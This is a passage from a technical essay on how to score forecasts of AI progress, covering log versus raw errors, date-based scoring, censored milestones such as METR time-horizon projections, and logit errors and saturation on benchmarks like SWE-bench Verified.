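Bracher and colleagues defend raw units for epidemics. They argue that a score should penalize forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, whereas a relative measure penalizes both equally. Bolin and Wallin make a similar point about their own score. If a county's case count depends on its population, removing the effect of scale gives each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one.

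Raw CRPS is also directly linked to costs. Suppose a utility pays C for each megawatt of capacity and loses L for each megawatt it is short. Its best purchase is the 1 − C/L quantile of its forecast, and pinball loss at that quantile measures how much a bad forecast costs it. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* that averaging this loss over buyers with different values of C and L gives CRPS. The derivation uses megawatts rather than log megawatts because buyers pay by the megawatt.

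The choice of score also depends on the decision a forecast informs. Gerding and colleagues scored Covid-19 forecasts by the avoidable shortages that would have resulted if officials had used them to divide 15,000 units of medical supplies among American states. For 3 January 2022, the model with the second-best weighted interval score among ten models had the third-worst allocation score. It had forecast many individual states well but misjudged their needs relative to one another. Averaged over 13 weeks, the two rankings were broadly similar.

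### When to report both scales

A log-scale CRPS is enough for time horizons, training compute and prices, because the usual question is whether the forecaster understood the growth rate. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) used only this score in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19*. Similarly, they wanted to score multiplicative errors, and to limit the effect of the extreme forecasts that models often produce during exponential growth.

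For data-center power demand or AI spending, where absolute amounts matter too, it makes sense to report both the raw and log scores. Pic and colleagues show that a weighted sum of the two would still be proper, but someone would have to decide how many megawatts of error are as bad as an error of one doubling. Separate scores let readers decide that themselves. If the two rankings differ, a breakdown by forecast origin can show whether one or two recent, large values caused the difference.

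## Should a forecast be scored on the value or on the date it is reached?

A trend line forecasts both the value of a series on a given date and the date the series will reach a given value. In the running example, both forecasts for month 12 are wrong by one doubling. But the low forecaster's line reaches the actual value of 240 minutes in month 24, which is 12 months late, while the high forecaster's line reaches it in month 8, which is 4 months early. Measured in months, the high forecast's error is a third of the low forecast's.

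### From doublings to months

Let e be the forecast's log error, in doublings, on the date when the series actually reached the threshold. If e is −1, the forecast line still has one doubling to go on that date, and it covers that distance at its own speed. So

date error = −e × (the forecast's doubling time)

where a positive result means that the forecast date was too late. The low forecast doubles every 12 months, so its date error is +12 months. The high forecast doubles every 4 months, so its date error is −4. How the actual series grew before or after reaching the threshold makes no difference. If the forecast is a curve on the log scale, the formula still works with its average doubling time between the two dates.

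Errors in months are not comparable across series, because the same error in value converts to more months when a series changes more slowly. A 10% error in value is 0.14 doublings. This is about three weeks for training compute, which doubles every 5.2 months, and nearly five years for a technology whose cost falls by 2% a year.

On a steep trend, even large errors in the value change the date it is reached only a little. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human task times could shift METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated for models since 2023.

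Scoring the date also works when the forecast value becomes infinite. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the first doubling time. A forecast whose first doubling takes 4 months therefore reaches infinity at month 40. If the actual series starts with a doubling of 4.4 months and speeds up in the same way, it reaches infinity at month 44. The value error at month 40 is infinite, but the forecast date for any threshold is at most 4 months off. This could matter for AI, since Kwa and colleagues note that a future artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon.

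### Months ahead or behind

An analyst who wants equal errors in growth to count equally can instead look up when the actual series reached the forecast value. The low forecast for month 12 was 120 minutes, which the series reached in month 6, so it was 6 months behind. The high forecast was 480 minutes, which the series will reach in month 18 if it keeps growing at the same rate, so it was 6 months ahead.

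| | Value error at month 12 | Date error for 240 minutes | Position relative to the actual series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low forecast | −1 doubling | 12 months late | 6 months behind |
| High forecast | +1 doubling | 4 months early | 6 months ahead |

This measure multiplies the value error by the actual doubling time, which is the same for every forecaster. However, nobody can score the high forecast until month 18. If progress stalls in month 13, that forecast will look further ahead of actual progress each month.

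A related measure is the pace of progress, which is actual growth divided by predicted growth. It is 2 for the low forecast and 0.67 for the high one. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) used it to grade *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025. Progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%.

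If a pace lasts, it can be converted into a date. The scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, about 2.7 years after publication. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would take 4.2 years, until mid-2029, and at 0.75 times, it would take until the end of 2028. The method of averaging matters about as much as the new data did. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58% to 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, but a median of 84% over individual predictions, which would put superintelligence in mid-2028. They prefer the category averages. Before counting any speedup from AI doing AI research, they also expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

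### One table of probabilities

If a series never falls, probability distributions over its values can be converted exactly into distributions over the dates it reaches them, and vice versa. The longest time horizon of any model so far is such a series, because later models can raise the record but not lower it. The record has reached 240 minutes by a given date if and only if its value on that date is at least 240 minutes, so the two events have the same probability.

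The next table gives these probabilities for a version of the low forecast. The forecaster thinks growth will be steady but is unsure of the rate, and gives it a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of one doubling a year.

| Chance that the record is at least | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 16% | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| 240 minutes | 0.1% | 16% | 50% | 63% |
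| 480 minutes | 0% | 2% | 31% | 50% |

The column for month 12 is a forecast of the value on that date, and the row for 240 minutes is a forecast of the arrival date. CRPS adds up squared probability errors. Adding them down the column, over all thresholds, scores the value forecast, and adding them along the row, over all dates, scores the arrival forecast. The forecaster gave a 16% chance that the record would reach 240 minutes by month 12. It did, so that cell adds a squared error of 0.71 to both sums. Forecasters can still rank differently on the two scores, because the rest of each sum comes from different cells.

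A quantile forecast of a value can be restated as a forecast of the date it is reached. Cotra's 20th percentile for the end of 2026 is 15 hours, which implies an 80% chance of reaching 15 hours by then.

Squared error rewards forecasters for reporting their mean, which can imply different rates of progress for values and dates. Suppose growth starts from 60 minutes and is equally likely to be one, two or three doublings a year. The median forecast for month 12 is 240 minutes, and the median date for reaching 240 minutes is month 12. But the mean value in month 12 is 280 minutes, and the mean date for reaching 240 minutes is month 14.7. Squared error in minutes therefore rewards a forecaster for reporting faster progress than their median, while squared error in months rewards them for reporting slower progress. Absolute error rewards reporting the median, which implies the same rate of progress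 in both cases.

If a series can reverse direction, its value on a given date doesn't show whether it reached a threshold earlier. A price might dip below a dollar and rise again, so it is more likely to have been below a dollar at some point by December than to be below a dollar in December. Scoring the lowest price so far makes the two probabilities equal, because that figure never rises.

### Flat trends and "never"

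A forecaster who expected only 0.1 doublings a year would have forecast 64 minutes for month 12, which is 1.9 doublings too low. That forecast reaches 240 minutes after 20 years, which is 19 years late. With no growth, the value error is only slightly larger, at 2 doublings, but the date error is infinite because the forecast never reaches 240 minutes. If the trend falls by 0.1 doublings a year, the line crosses 240 minutes only when extended backwards, 20 years before the forecast origin.

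An analyst who refits a trend to many resampled versions of a short, noisy series can get all of these results, which makes the average date meaningless. The median date is still usable if the analyst counts lines that never reach the threshold as later than all the others.

Predictive distributions have a similar problem. The forecaster in the table gives a 16% chance to zero or negative growth, in which case the record never reaches 240 minutes. If the record does reach it, CRPS adds 0.16², or about 0.025 years, for every calendar year after that date, so the total is infinite. Even a 1% chance of never reaching 240 minutes makes the score infinite.

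Stopping the sum at an end date chosen in advance solves this problem. The forecaster's arrival score is then 7.3 months if the sum stops three years after the forecast origin and 13 months if it stops after ten years, so scores are comparable only if they use the same end date. "Never" and "after the end date" count as the same outcome, which is reasonable because no one can tell them apart on the end date.

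### Events that have not happened yet

Most interesting AI milestones have not been reached yet, and scoring only those that have favours forecasters who expect fast progress. For example, the slow and fast forecasters from the discussion of percentage errors both start from 60 minutes at two origins. The slow one always expects one doubling a year and the fast one three, and each is right at one of the origins. The slow forecaster therefore predicts that 240 minutes will be reached in month 24, and the fast one predicts month 8. If the data stop twelve months after each origin, they show 240 minutes being reached only in the year of fast growth, in month 8. On that single event, the fast forecaster is exactly right and the slow one is 16 months late.

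The year of slow growth also provides evidence, because the fast forecaster expected 240 minutes in month 8 and it hadn't been reached by month 12. To use this evidence, the analyst can replace every forecast or actual date after month 12 with month 12. The fast forecaster is then right in the fast year and 4 months off in the slow one, and the reverse is true of the slow forecaster, so they tie, as they should.

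Medical statisticians have studied this problem for decades, because many patients are still alive when a study ends. They call these patients' dates of death censored. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) predicts mortality using one set of hospital records in which only about 2.6% of patients had a recorded date of death.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive proper scores for such data from the same idea as in the example: cut off the forecast where the data stop, then score what remains. With F(s) for the forecast probability of arrival by date s, and c for the date when the data stop, CRPS becomes

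if the event happened at T: ∫₀ᵀ F(s)² ds + ∫ᵀᶜ (1 − F(s))² ds

if it has not happened by c: ∫₀ᶜ F(s)² ds

The logarithmic score becomes −log f(T) if the event happened, where f is the forecast density, and −log(1 − F(c)) if it did not.

Small changes to these formulas can make a score improper. Avati and colleagues proposed a version of CRPS in which the integral after T runs to infinity, and believed it was proper, but Jonkers and colleagues note that later work showed it need not be. With a fixed cut-off c, this version penalises forecasters for doubting that the event will have happened by a given date after c, but only if it happened before c. It never penalises them for being too sure that the event will have happened by then. Someone who gives a 50% chance to arrival before the cut-off, and spreads the rest evenly over the following ten years, can improve their expected score by five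 months by claiming that if the event doesn't happen before the cut-off, it will happen the day after. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, calls a score proper only if the true distribution does best under every possible pattern of censoring.

Jonkers and colleagues also warn against using the forecast to fill in what happened after the cut-off. In their simulations, scores computed this way sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true distribution. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) adapts four standard scores to censored data, but proves them proper only under certain conditions. Another traditional measure, concordance, assesses how well predictions rank cases, according to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022). It would be a poor test of AI timelines, because someone who put every milestone in the right order but ten years too late would get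 a perfect score.

When patients leave a study at different times, statisticians need weights to make up for the missing cases. A backtest with a single end date avoids this problem, but the problem returns if researchers retire a benchmark because models have become too good at it. The usual methods assume that the time observation ends is unrelated to when the event would have happened, but here observation ends because progress was fast.

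The exact date when a series crossed a threshold may also be unknown. METR, for example, sometimes measures models well after their release and skips some altogether. The logarithmic score can then use the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole interval in which the crossing must lie.

A simpler approach is to ask yes-or-no questions with deadlines, such as whether any model will have a time horizon of 240 minutes by the end of a given quarter. Each question can be given an ordinary Brier or logarithmic score, and a series of them with evenly spaced deadlines approximates CRPS for the date. A question can resolve as "yes" before its deadline but can't resolve as "no" until the deadline has passed, so an analyst who scores each question as soon as it resolves will have too many yeses at first and will again favour forecasters who expected fast progress. Scoring only questions whose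 deadlines have passed is fairer.

### METR's one-month projection

Kwa and colleagues projected when a model would first have a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central date was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval starts in mid-2028, but its end is given as mid-2031 in the paper's introduction and mid-2030 in its conclusion. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave an earlier date, with about a 50% probability of reaching one month by the end of 2027.

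No model had reached one month by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the update by Kinniment and colleagues put the latest models at about a working week. The arrival date therefore can't be scored yet. The wait so far is weak evidence, because a forecaster who gave a 0% chance of arrival by now has a logarithmic score of 0, and one who gave 5% scores 0.05.

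Lower thresholds on the same trend line are more informative. Counting back from mid-2029 at one doubling every 207 days puts a time horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, in about May 2028, at least 17 months later than it was reached. The line also implies a time horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026, which is 2.5 doublings too low. The two errors are equivalent, since 2.5 doublings at 207 days each take about 17 months. However, METR has changed its tasks since the projection.

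The end of 2027 will be the first real test of the one-month date. The long-run trend gives less than a 10% chance of arrival by then, and the faster trend about 50%. The faster trend's logarithmic score will be about 0.7 whether or not a model gets there in time. The long-run trend's score will be above 2.3 if one does and below 0.11 if none does.

The interval score cannot be computed until the value is reached. If that happened in mid-2027, a year before the interval starts, the penalty at the 80% level would be ten years. The total score would be 12 years for the interval in the conclusion and 13 for the wider one in the introduction. Such a miss would not be evidence of a mistake in the calculation, because Kwa and colleagues excluded future changes in the trend from the interval. They said that most of their uncertainty came from those changes and from doubts about whether the tasks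 represent real work.

### A timeline forecast from November 2026

Forecasts of when AI will reach some general level of ability are harder to score. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

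That last forecast has a deadline, so it can be scored in January 2028. Forecasters at the two ends of the range will then have Brier scores of 0.12 and 0.42, and the outcome will determine who gets the lower score. But one result will be only weak evidence of who had the better judgement, because the forecaster with the lower score will have given the outcome less than twice the probability that the other did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

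The forecast for the researcher milestone also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If one happens, the forecast lapses without being resolved. Companies or governments are most likely to slow down when the milestone looks close, so forecasts would tend to lapse just when fast progress was about to prove them right. When observation ends would then depend on the event being forecast, as it does when researchers retire a benchmark because models have beaten it.

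The threshold is uncertain too. In an earlier update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which time horizon, if any, corresponds to a related milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he cut the time horizon he thought it required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That cut is 1.6 doublings, so on a steady trend with his four-month doubling time, it alone brings the date forward by about six months. If the date turns out wrong, an analyst who sees only the date can't tell whether Kokotajlo misjudged the trend or the threshold.

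Intermediate forecasts can provide evidence much sooner. In August 2026, the group's most aggressive model forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November. Based on a METR report on Anthropic, the group now estimates that this has happened. If so, the forecast's logarithmic score is above 3.2. The group has started looking for the flaw in its model, though the estimate is rough because METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

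### Which decisions need dates

For some decisions, the date is fixed and the quantity has to be chosen. A utility has to decide how many megawatts to have ready in 2028, and an evaluator writing tests for next spring's models has to decide how long the tasks should be. For them, the relevant measure is the error in the value, expressed as a log error or in megawatts. Knowing that the forecast would have been right eight months later is little help to them.

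Other decisions depend on when a fixed threshold is reached. A company may want better security in place before its models can do a month of work unaided, or a legislature may want a law in force by then. Being wrong in one direction is usually worse than being wrong in the other. If each month late is nine times as bad as each month early, the best target is the 10% quantile of the arrival date, and the matching score is pinball loss at that quantile. An analyst who has only value forecasts can find the same date by taking the first date on which the forecast gives a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold.

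*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tying plans to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own. A trigger reduces the need for a long-range date forecast, but it has to come early enough to leave time for a response. The warning time is the number of doublings between the trigger and the threshold, multiplied by the actual doubling time. Faisal reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a response takes a year, the trigger has to be 3.3 doublings below the threshold, at about a tenth of its value. For a threshold of one month, the trigger would be a time horizon of about 17 hours.

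## How should errors be measured on benchmarks with a maximum score?

A model's accuracy on a fixed test can't exceed 100%, and on a multiple-choice test it rarely falls far below what guessing would give. Neither differences nor ratios work well across this whole scale. Suppose a forecaster predicts 50% on one benchmark and 90% on another, and the actual scores are 55% and 95%. Both forecasts are 5 percentage points too low, but on the second benchmark the model got half as many questions wrong as predicted, 5% instead of 10%.

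The logit captures this difference. For an accuracy p it is

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

which is zero at 50% and goes to plus or minus infinity as p approaches 100% or 0%. The logit error is the logit of the forecast minus the logit of the outturn.

| Measure | Forecast 50%, outturn 55% | Forecast 90%, outturn 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Error in points | −5 | −5 |
| Absolute percentage error | 9% | 5% |
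| Log error of the failure rate | +0.15 doublings | +1 doubling |
| Logit error | −0.20 | −0.75 |

The second miss is the smaller one when measured by percentage error. Percentage error also depends on the arbitrary choice to score successes, since scoring failures instead would give errors of 11% and 100%. Errors in points and in logits are the same size either way. The log error of the failure rate works well for high scores but barely registers misses at low scores. If a forecaster predicts 1% and the model scores 2%, the failure rates are almost equal, at 99% and 98%, while the logit error is −0.70.

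Between about 20% and 80%, the choice between percentage points and logits makes little difference, since one point is worth 0.04 logits at 50% and 0.06 at 80%. Points are the right unit when each mistake does the same harm. For someone who has to correct every wrong answer, a score five points above the forecast means 50 fewer corrections per thousand questions than expected, whatever the forecast was.

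### Errors on an S-curve

The logit plays the same role for an S-curve as the logarithm does for an exponential. In METR's formula, the logit of the success probability is β(log h − log t), where h is the time horizon and t is the task's length. For tasks of a fixed length, the logit error is therefore β times the log error of the time horizon.

In the running example, the time horizon reached 240 minutes, and the forecasts were 120 and 480. Suppose each doubling of the time horizon adds 1 to the logit. The two forecasts then imply these accuracies on four tests, each made up of tasks of one length:

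| Task length | Low forecast | Outturn | High forecast | Errors in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% | −2.9 and +1.1 |
| 1 hour | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | −15.0 and +7.2 |
| 4 hours | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | −23.1 and +23.1 |
| 16 hours | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | −7.2 and +15.0 |

The logit errors are −1 and +1 in every row. In points, the high forecast has the smaller error on easy tests and the larger error on hard ones, so ranking forecasts by point error depends partly on which tests the analyst included.

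Errors in percentage points also shrink as a benchmark saturates, even if the forecasting method is bad. Suppose a method always expects a gain of 1 logit a year when the true gain is 2. Starting from a score of 50%, its one-year forecast is 15 points too low. The forecast it makes a year later is 2.9 points too low, and the one a year after that is 0.4 points too low. In a rolling-origin test, the method would seem to improve rapidly.

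### Noise near the top

Logit errors have the opposite weakness, because they magnify small differences near 100%. If a test has n questions and a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On the logit scale this becomes approximately 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 300 questions:

| True accuracy | Expected wrong answers | Standard error in points | Standard error in logits |
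|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 2.9 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 30 | 1.7 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 15 | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.6 | 0.58 |

On a 300-question benchmark, getting one more question right at 99% accuracy raises the logit of the score by 0.41, about 30 times as much as at 50%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% also has a 5% chance of a perfect score, which has an infinite logit.

Adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to the counts keeps the logit finite, but a perfect score then has a logit of 6.4 on 300 questions and 5.3 on 100. A better solution is to apply the logarithmic score to each question. If the forecast accuracy is p and the model gets a share s right, the average penalty is

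−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

Cross-entropy stays finite when a model scores 100%. Compared with a perfect forecast, it adds a penalty of 0.005 for predicting 50% when the actual score is 55%, and 0.017 for predicting 90% when the actual score is 95%. The second penalty is about three times the first, which is similar to the ratio between the two errors in logits.

Wrong answer keys are a separate problem, which adding questions won't solve. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and a model is always marked wrong on those questions. If its accuracy on the sound questions rises from 98% to 99%, its failure rate on them halves and its logit rises by 0.70. But its measured score rises only from 95.1% to 96.0%, or 0.23 logits.

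Scores also depend on how the model is tested. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, note that random variation between runs can change a score by 1 to 3 points and different testing software can change it by more than 5. A 5-point change is as large as the entire miss in the opening example.

### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

Guessing gives an expected 25% on a test with four options per question, so a score of 25% is no evidence of ability. The usual correction rescales the score s to the range between the floor f and the ceiling c:

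q = (s − f) / (c − f)

The analyst then takes the logit of q. If the forecast on a four-option test is 30% and the actual score is 35%, the corrected values are 6.7% and 13.3%, so the model's advantage over guessing is twice what the forecaster expected. The logit error is −0.77, compared with −0.23 without the correction.

The ceiling is harder to set, and logit errors are very sensitive to it. If the forecast is 90% and the actual score is 95%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 97% changes the logit error from −0.75 to −1.31.

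Estimated ceilings can be unreliable, and two estimates for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, disagree. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions, and judged those problems extremely difficult or impossible to pass. That is about 82 problems, which implies a ceiling near 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates an error rate of 5% to 10%, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%.

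The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, and progress had slowed, so a plateau just below 84% looked plausible. By September, the best model had reached 97%, according to Vals AI. Contamination may explain part of the increase. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. An analyst who had fixed the ceiling at 84% could not calculate a logit error for later scores above it. It is safer to use 100% unless the evidence for a lower ceiling is strong, and to check whether a lower ceiling changes the ranking of forecasts.

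### Backtests of benchmark forecasts

In an early study, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He adjusted the compute figures for models trained on more data than was optimal for their size. According to Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), Owen could predict average performance across the tasks but not performance on individual tasks. Averaging helps because scores on different tasks rise steeply at different times, so the average rises more smoothly than the score on any one task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites Owen's observation that forecasting is especially hard before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

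Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. Two methods use an S-curve to predict benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. The other four first extrapolate a general measure of ability along a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. One measure is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The other, PC-1, is the single combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models.

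They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups and tested it on the next one. The table gives root-mean-square errors, in points, for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten.

| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

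Using a general measure of ability as an intermediate step helped when the forecast started from the release date. The differences are uncertain, because few models were on the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months. The comparison also includes no naive forecast, such as "no change", which might do well over two months, so it is hard to judge whether an error of 8.2 points is good.

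### The SWE-bench forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo method to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified for January 2026. They predicted 54% for models running in a simple agent program and 87% for the best agents built by then.

The actual scores came soon afterwards. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got the top score, 76.8%, when the benchmark's maintainers ran current models in one simple agent. Vals AI got 76.4% for the same model with the same kind of agent. The best score with any agent was the 80.9% that OpenAI cites.

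| Forecast | Outturn | Error in points | Log error of the failure rate | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, 54% | 76.8% | −22.8 | +0.99 doublings | −1.04 |
| Best agent, 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 | −0.56 doublings | +0.46 |

The forecast for the best agents was better on every measure. The other forecast was too low, with a predicted failure rate twice the actual one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low. Their method ignored models trained to reason at length, and their agent differed from the one in the later tests.

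They also expected a much wider gap between simple and elaborate agents. When they wrote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple agent and 62.2% with the best public one, a gap of 1.2 logits. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* attributes the 80.9% to Opus 4.5, so the gap for that model was about 0.25 logits. Because the gap narrowed even in logits, the benchmark's maximum score alone does not explain the change.

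Measuring the errors in time gives a similar result. The forecasts had the best agents reaching 90% in about March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027) and simple agents reaching it in January 2028. Vals AI had recorded scores well above 90% with a simple agent by September 2026, so the first date was at most about six months off and the second was at least 16 months too late.

### Forecasting an ability that has no maximum

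An alternative is to forecast general ability and convert it into scores only at the end. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a formula from educational testing, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or compute. To fix the scale, it sets the ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150.

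To forecast a benchmark, an analyst extrapolates C and puts the result into the formula. If α and D are right, the logit error of the score is α times the error in C. Epoch AI lists the same difficulty, 145.4, for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, but different slopes (α), 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model at 145 should score 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. An error of 5 index points in this range therefore changes the forecast by 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the frontier would take about two and a half years to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

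*A benchmark is a sensor* explains that such differences can come from how much the questions vary in difficulty. A test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models sharply, but only over a narrow range of ability. If the difficulty varies, the test covers a wider range with fewer questions at each level.

The method's main assumption is that one number can describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, shows this assumption failing on SWE-bench Verified, where the formula's predictions were too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even when several of a model's scores are known, predicting the others is imprecise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 new models using only older models' results and five scores from each new one. The median error was 4.83 points, even though the predictions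 did not involve extrapolating a trend over time.

The forecaster also has to know the benchmark's difficulty and slope in advance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and most of the data lie on the flat part of the curve. Forecasts of scores on those benchmarks would then tend to be too low.

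The curve also may not be an S. The paper tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, with a typical error of 9.7 points against 9.9 for the S-curve. If the straight line were right, errors in points would be proportional to errors in ability until the score reached the ceiling, and logits would distort them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos provide some evidence for logits. They tried seven ways of transforming scores before predicting missing ones, and their best method for filling in every gap used logits. They still reported its error in points, which readers find easier to understand.

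A backtest of the index needs no correction for a ceiling. The paper's extrapolation from just before reasoning models arrived slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But Epoch AI re-estimates every value as new results arrive, so a backtest that uses today's values includes data from after the forecast was made. An analyst can avoid this by re-estimating the index at each forecast origin from the scores available then. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection, that ability may have no natural unit. If so, a steady rise in the index would be partly a product of the formula.

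### Distributions on a bounded scale

A normal distribution in points can assign probability to impossible scores. With a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 9 points, its 90% interval runs from 75% to 105%, and it gives a 13% chance of a score above 100%. Moving that probability to exactly 100% always improves the CRPS, but only by 0.04 points here, so the CRPS barely penalises the mistake.

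A beta distribution avoids the problem because it covers only values between 0 and 1. With the same mean and standard deviation, its 90% interval is about 72% to 99%. Epoch AI uses beta distributions for the scatter of scores around the S-curve and makes the standard deviation proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected score. If the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, it is 4.4 points at 95% and 2 points at 99%. A beta density can be zero or infinite at exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first raises scores below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers scores above 99.9% to 99.9%.

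The other common choice is the logit-normal distribution, in which the logit of the score is normally distributed. It follows naturally from a forecast of ability with normal uncertainty. With a median of 90% and a standard deviation of 1 logit, its 90% interval runs from 63% to 98%. As with logarithms, quantiles of the logit convert directly to points, but the mean does not.

CRPS in points has the same imbalance as a point forecast's error. If both forecasts from the running example are logit-normal with a standard deviation of 1 logit, then on the test of one-hour tasks the low one has a CRPS of about 9.5 points and the high one about 4, but both score 0.60 in logits. CRPS is still proper when computed in logits because the logit is strictly increasing. Near the ceiling, noise dominates the logits, so CRPS in points is the better choice there, though every forecast will score well.

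### When to drop a saturated test

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its top models are close to the highest score reached so far and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from noise. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study were saturated by this definition.

Akhtar and colleagues test for saturation by comparing the best model with the fifth best. On Vals AI's final list for SWE-bench Verified, these models scored 97.0% and 95.4%. With 500 questions, the difference would have to exceed about 2.4 points to be significant at the 95% level, so the 1.6-point gap could be chance. However, the saturation index depends heavily on how the formula treats the number of questions. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number to stop very large tests from dominating. This gives SWE-bench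 Verified an index of 0.92, which they class as very high. Using all 500 questions gives 0.17, which they class as low.

Analysts should choose which tests to include in a backtest based on scores at the forecast origin, not on later scores. Excluding tests because they later saturated removes the cases of fastest progress, which favors forecasters who predicted slow progress. Suppose two tests both start at 50%, and a year later the best scores are 60% and 98%. One forecaster predicted 60% for both and another predicted 98% for both, so each has an average error of 19 points. If the analyst drops the second test because it has saturated, the first forecaster's error falls to zero and the second's rises to 38 points.

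A reasonable rule is to include a test if the best score at the origin is between 10% and 90% of the way from floor to ceiling, and to keep it for the whole lead time. However, leaving out new, hard tests near the floor will make forecasting look easier than it is, because their scores are the hardest to forecast and can rise very fast. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI.

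If a test saturates during the lead time, the analyst can replace any forecast or actual score above 95% with 95% before calculating logit errors. A forecast of 99% and an actual score of 97% then count as equal, but a forecast of 80% still has an error of 1.56 logits. The same rule helps when testers retire a benchmark, as Vals AI did with SWE-bench Verified. If the last score was above 95%, later models would probably have stayed there, so the analyst can still score forecasts for dates after testing stopped.

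## What happens to a score when the true value is uncertain or revised?

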